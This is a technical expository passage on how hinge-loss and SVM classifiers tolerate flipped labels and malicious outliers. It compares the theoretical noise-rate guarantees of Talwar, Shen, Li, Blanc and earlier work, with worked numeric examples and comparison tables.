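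In the 21-point example without an intercept, all twenty clean points have the same value of y·x, so ρ = 1 and τ = 0. After rescaling, γ is 1/L and P is 1, so the condition becomes 20/L > 1, and the guarantee holds for L below 20. This threshold is exact, because the total hinge loss for slopes w between 0 and 1 is 20(1 − w) + 1 + wL, which falls as w rises to 1 only if L is below 20.

The condition is also fairly accurate on Long and Servedio's four points, where random label flips can make a convex loss misclassify the two penalizers. With 10 percent of labels flipped, the condition guarantees that the hinge loss classifies the penalizers correctly when γ is at least 0.068. The hinge fit misclassifies them when γ is below 0.052.

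If an isolated group makes up a fraction ε of the clean data, ρ is at most ε for its members, and the condition protects them only up to a noise rate of about εγ, the same order as Long and Servedio's limit for all convex losses. Talwar's guarantee is better than that limit only because it excludes data with many small, isolated groups.

The proof also covers some nonconvex losses, at any fit where the gradient is zero, but it requires a steepness of at least 1 at every margin below 1/2, which rules out every bounded loss. Under a convex loss, badly misclassified points continue to affect the fit. This gives outliers their influence, but it also lets clean points correct a bad fit, which they could not do under the ramp loss.

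### Flipped labels mostly cancel

The combined pull P depends on whether the adversary can choose positions. Suppose there are 100,000 training points with 10,000 features each, and the inputs have length about 1 and vary equally in all directions. Their standard deviation in any one direction is then 1/√10,000, or 0.01.

An adversary who can place 1,000 outliers freely puts them all at the same position at distance 1, for a combined pull of 1,000. An adversary who can only flip labels has to use existing points. If the inputs are Gaussian, the 1,000 points furthest out in a given direction average 2.67 standard deviations, and flipping their labels produces a pull of only about 27 in that direction. The rest of each point's vector is spread over thousands of other directions, where the pulls mostly cancel.

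Talwar proves a bound of this kind for every subset of m points from a log-concave distribution with d features. Up to a constant, P is at most

√m + m·log(2n/m)/√d.

If the data come from several clusters, one adds m times the largest distance of a cluster's centre from the origin.

Under malicious noise, P can be as large as ηn, so the condition holds only for η up to order γρ. Under adversarial label noise, P is smaller by a factor of about √d. If γ is a large enough multiple of 1/√d, the hinge fit still classifies almost all clean points correctly when the adversary flips a constant fraction of the labels. The clean data must be a mixture of a few log-concave clusters whose centres are within a distance of order γ from the origin. Talwar does not give a value for this fraction of labels.

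In the experiments on the Enron emails, real emails with flipped labels did far less harm than outliers placed at chosen positions, which is consistent with this distinction.

A margin of 1/√d is easy to meet, because most points in a Gaussian cloud are about that far from any boundary through its centre, but Talwar's proof requires a margin several times larger. For a Gaussian cluster and β = 0.01, the proof uses pancakes that extend 6.1 standard deviations to either side, so γ must be at least 12 standard deviations, which is 0.12 with 10,000 features.

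### Malicious noise without a margin

Kearns and Li's limit on the rate of malicious noise is ε/(1 + ε) for a target error of ε. Awasthi and colleagues note that this limit holds even when the clean inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere.

For many years, efficient algorithms tolerated far fewer outliers than this limit allows. Kearns and Li's efficient algorithm works for any clean distribution but tolerates a rate of only about ε/d. For uniform data on a sphere, Kalai and colleagues showed in 2005 that averaging the vectors y·x tolerates about ε/√d. They raised this to about ε/d^(1/4) by first removing pairs of points that are very close together. Uniform points in many dimensions are rarely close, whereas outliers that all shift the average in the same direction must be. In 2009, Klivans, Long and Servedio looked for directions in which the data vary unusually widely and removed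 the most extreme points. Their method tolerates about ε²/log(d/ε) on the sphere and ε³/log²(d/ε) on log-concave data.

The localization method of Awasthi and colleagues raised this tolerance to order ε by fitting the hinge loss in successively narrower bands. A single hinge fit tolerates much less because the adversary can place every outlier directly opposite w*, where the pull against w* is strongest. The later bands exclude such points, so the tolerance depends on outliers placed inside a band. The last band has a width of order ε and holds a fraction of order ε of the clean data. If η is also of order ε and the adversary puts all its outliers there, they make up a constant fraction of the band's points, which a hinge fit can tolerate only if the constant is small.

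The outliers inside a band could still lie in the same direction. The algorithm therefore gives each point a weight between 0 and 1 before each fit, so that the weighted variance in the band is not too large in any direction.

### Weights that cap the variance

Shen applied the same weighting idea once, to the whole dataset, and combined it with Talwar's conditions. The algorithm has three steps:

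1. Discard points that are much further from the origin than clean points should be.
2. Give each point a weight q between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to at least (1 − ξ)n, where ξ is an upper limit on the share of outliers. In every direction u, the sum of q(u·x)² divided by n must stay below a cap, which Shen sets at about twice what the clean data could produce.
3. Minimize the weighted hinge loss over all w of length at most 1/γ.

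Step 2 has infinitely many constraints, one for each direction, but each is linear in the weights. For any proposed weights, a singular value decomposition finds the direction with the largest weighted sum. If that direction satisfies the cap, so do all the others. If not, the solver adds the violated constraint and repeats the process. The whole procedure takes polynomial time.

Suppose again that there are 10,000 features, and that 1 percent of the points are outliers at the same position at distance 1. In their direction, they add 0.01 to the mean square, while the clean data have a variance of 0.0001. If the cap leaves room for another 0.0001, the outliers' average weight can be at most 0.01, which reduces their combined pull from 0.01n to 0.0001n. The adversary does better by placing them at distance 0.1, where they add exactly 0.0001 and keep their full weight, for a combined pull of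 0.001n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no placement can produce a larger pull. In general, the pull is at most n√ξ times the square root of the cap.

Reweighting can remove at most ξn of weight in total, so the clean neighbours of a misclassified point lose little, and their pull on w is still at least of order γ(ρ − 2ξ)n. When γ and the square root of the cap are both proportional to 1/√d, the comparison does not depend on the number of features d, and the tolerable noise rate is a constant.

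### How large the constant is

Shen's main theorem was the first to show that an efficient algorithm can tolerate a constant rate of malicious noise, one that depends on neither the target error ε nor the margin. It makes these assumptions:

- The clean inputs come from a mixture of at most 64 equally large log-concave clusters, each with a variance of at most 1/d in every direction.
- The cluster centres are within 2γ of the origin.
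- The margin γ is at least 16·log(2/ε)/√d.
- The noise rate η is at most 2^(−32).

The constant 2^(−32) is about 1 in 4.3 billion. At this rate, a dataset of a million points would usually contain no outliers. Shen made little attempt to optimize the constant, and it depends heavily on the number of clusters. For ε = 0.01, the general condition behind the theorem allows about 7 outliers per billion points with 64 clusters and about 7 per million with two. Shen says the approach cannot bring the tolerated outlier rate close to one half.

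The margin assumption is strong. At ε = 0.01, it requires every clean point to be at least 85 standard deviations from the true boundary, regardless of the number of features.

Under the same assumptions, Talwar's condition for the unweighted hinge loss allows a rate of roughly 0.3/√d if all points lie within distance 1 of the origin. This falls below 2^(−32) only when d exceeds about 10^18, so for any realistic number of features, the proven guarantee is better without the weights. Shen's theorem instead answers the theoretical question of whether the tolerable rate must shrink with the margin.

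In *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, Zeng and Shen (2025) extended the method to classifiers that depend on only a few features. Their version requires dense pancakes only for a restricted set of directions.

### Outliers that match the clean variance

*Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) examines why the tolerated rate is so small. The weights respond only to variance, so the adversary can place outliers as far out as the variance cap allows.

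Suppose the clean data have a variance of 1 in some direction and a fraction η = 1/10,000 of the n points are outliers. If the outliers are 100 standard deviations out, they add 100²/10,000 = 1 to the mean square, so a cap at twice the clean variance leaves them at full weight. Their combined pull is 0.01n, or √η times n. Outliers one standard deviation out would have a pull of only 0.0001n.

These outliers show up in the average of (u·x)⁴, which is 3 for clean Gaussian data. They add 100⁴/10,000 = 10,000 to it. Li therefore generalizes step 2 of Shen's algorithm to cap the average of (u·x)^(2t), where t = 1 gives Shen's method. The outliers' pull is then at most of order η^(1 − 1/(2t))·n, multiplied by a constant that grows with t.

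Checking a higher power in every direction is much harder than checking the variance. Li uses sum-of-squares programming, which turns the check into a problem about a single large matrix. The size of this matrix grows quickly:

| Power that the weights cap | Order of the outliers' pull, divided by n | At η = 0.0001 | Rows in the matrix for 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Shen) | η^(1/2) | 0.01 | 10,000 |
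| 4 | η^(3/4) | 0.001 | 50 million |
| 6 | η^(5/6) | 0.0005 | 170 billion |

Li's guarantee never covers a noise rate above ρ/4, even with very high powers, because the weights may also remove clean neighbours. With 64 clusters, Shen's proof gives ρ = 1/256, so the limit is about 0.1 percent.

Higher powers also help only if the number of clusters K is limited. In general, a bound on the clean data's moments must depend on K, although the constant in Li's bound does not. Suppose most of the data have variance 1, and two clusters, each containing 1/K of the data, lie on opposite sides of the origin at distance √K from it. The overall variance is about 3, while the fourth moment is about 2K. A cap low enough to exclude outliers would exclude these clean clusters too. Shen's limit of 64 clusters avoids the problem.

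### Barriers for one method and a limit for all

Li proves two barriers that apply only to methods that know the clean distribution through a limited number of its moments.

One of them shows that variance-based weights cannot always do better than a pull of order √η·n. Suppose the clean data include two small clusters, with 2ηn points between them, at the distance where outliers just satisfy the cap. The adversary adds ηn mislabelled points to the same clusters. The weights depend only on positions, so they cannot distinguish these outliers from the clean points around them. If the weights can remove at most 2ηn points, on average at least a third of the outliers remain. In a mixture of equally large clusters, this construction needs about 1/η clusters, so the proof leaves open whether cleverer variance-based weights could do better with only 64 clusters.

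The other barrier is that the required margin grows with log(1/ε). Shen finds this unnatural because the margin is a property of the data, while the user chooses ε. On data with a margin of 50 standard deviations, for example, the theorem cannot guarantee an error rate below 8.8 percent. Li shows that the first 2t moments are not always enough to confirm that a pancake far from the centre is dense, because a distribution on t + 1 points can have the same moments and leave the pancake empty. A method that relies on moments alone therefore needs either t of order log(1/ε) or a margin that grows as ε shrinks.

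This does not prove that Shen's margin condition is necessary. Shen derives the density of the pancakes from the tails of log-concave distributions, which contain more information than a few moments. Shen expects that localization could remove the logarithm, and Li leaves this question open.

Li's third result binds every algorithm, including those with unlimited computing power. On data made up of log-concave clusters with a margin, no learner can guarantee an expected error on clean data below

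η/(2(1 − η)).

The proof uses Kearns and Li's argument, with whole clusters in place of the inputs u and v. The two candidate classifiers disagree on only one cluster, which holds a share η/(1 − η) of the clean data. The adversary adds enough wrongly labeled points to that cluster that the learner can only guess which classifier is correct. The guess is wrong half the time, which gives the bound.

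Shen nevertheless guarantees an arbitrarily small ε at a fixed noise rate, provided the margin is large enough. This is consistent with Li's result because the adversary in Li's proof needs a cluster small enough to outvote. If the clusters are equally large, the adversary can outvote one only if there are at least (1 − η)/η of them, which is 99 at a noise rate of 1 percent and over four billion at 2^(−32). With at most 64 clusters, each holds at least 1/64 of the clean data, which is far too much for Shen's adversary to outvote.

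A learner with unlimited computing power can reach the limit. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that the best guarantee is about η/(1 − η) for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, and half that for one that may answer at random. This settled a question open since 1999, when Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reduced the error by a factor of 6/7 with a reasonable sample size. Blanc's classifier picks at random among majority votes of up to seven simpler classifiers. The method works for any clean distribution and any class of rules learnable from a finite amount of data. But it must repeatedly find the rule with the fewest training errors, which is NP-hard for linear classifiers.

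Randomness is needed mainly when individual inputs make up a noticeable share of the data, as u and v do. Blanc shows how to convert the random classifier into a fixed one with about the same error when no single input is that common.

For nasty noise with a known input distribution, Blanc gives a learner with error near η but no efficient way to run it. For each candidate classifier, the learner calculates how much of the sample the adversary must have corrupted if that candidate is the true one. It then looks for a rule that disagrees with each candidate by at most about that amount. Klivans and colleagues built their polynomial method on this idea.

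### The tolerances compared

The last column of this table uses ε = 0.01, a million features, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 1/256. It omits unspecified constants, so only the entries for Kearns and Li's limit and for Shen are exact.

| Result | Assumptions about the clean data | Rate of malicious noise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li, limit for all learners | None | Below ε/(1 + ε) | 0.99% |
| Kearns and Li, efficient algorithm | None | ε/d | 0.000001% |
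| Single hinge fit | Log-concave | ε²/√d | 0.00001% |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Log-concave | ε | 1% |
| Long and Servedio's vote over votes | Margin | εγ√log(1/γ) | 0.15% |
| Talwar | Margin, dense pancakes | γρ | 0.04% |
| Shen | Margin, at most 64 log-concave clusters | 2^(−32) | 0.00000002% |
| Li, high powers | Margin, log-concave clusters | At most ρ/4 | At most 0.1% |

Localization has the highest tolerance among the efficient methods in this example, and it needs no margin. But its tolerance shrinks in proportion to ε, falling to about 0.0001 percent for an error of one in a million. The formulas for Talwar and Shen do not change at that error, but their assumptions become harder to meet, since Shen's theorem requires a margin of 232 standard deviations instead of 85.

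### Checking the conditions on real data

A user who has only the contaminated data cannot measure the margin of the clean data without knowing which points are outliers. However, not every clean point has to satisfy the margin. If a share α of them violates it, Talwar counts those points as additional outliers, and the error guarantee becomes α + β.

The pancake condition is easier to check than its definition suggests, because the proof uses pancakes only in the direction of the fitted w. A user can train the classifier, compute y(w·x) for a set of clean validation points, and count how many have similar values. Those points also give a direct estimate of the error rate, so the check is more useful for explaining why a classifier remains accurate despite bad labels than for deciding whether to trust it.

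The assumption about variance is doubtful for many datasets. The effects of flipped labels cancel because the inputs vary about equally in all directions, but real features often vary mostly along a few. Suppose inputs of length 1 have a variance of 0.1 in one direction. A typical point then extends 0.32 in that direction, compared with 0.01 for evenly spread data with 10,000 features. The effects of flipped labels could add up about 30 times as strongly, and the tolerable share of flips would fall by a similar factor.

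Shen's algorithm also needs an upper limit on the noise rate. Shen suggests that a value such as 1/4 would work, but the theorem's condition would then require ρ to be greater than 1, which is impossible. The guarantee holds only if the user already knows that the noise rate is tiny.

Neither Talwar nor Shen tests these conditions on real data. The closest evidence comes from poisoning experiments by Suya and colleagues. They measure the ratio of class separation to region size, which can stand in for γ, but only loosely because real classes overlap. The Enron emails have a ratio of 0.01. At that ratio, Talwar's condition could not guarantee anything beyond about 1 percent malicious noise, and the 3 percent used in the experiments did great damage. Classifiers trained on datasets with much larger ratios held up well.

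The conditions do not yet cover SVMs with kernels. Talwar's proof requires the number of training points to grow in proportion to the number of features, and a kernel can correspond to infinitely many features. Randomly projecting the feature vectors onto about 1/γ² dimensions first avoids this problem and roughly preserves the margin. It is an open question whether the usual kernel SVM is equally robust without this step.
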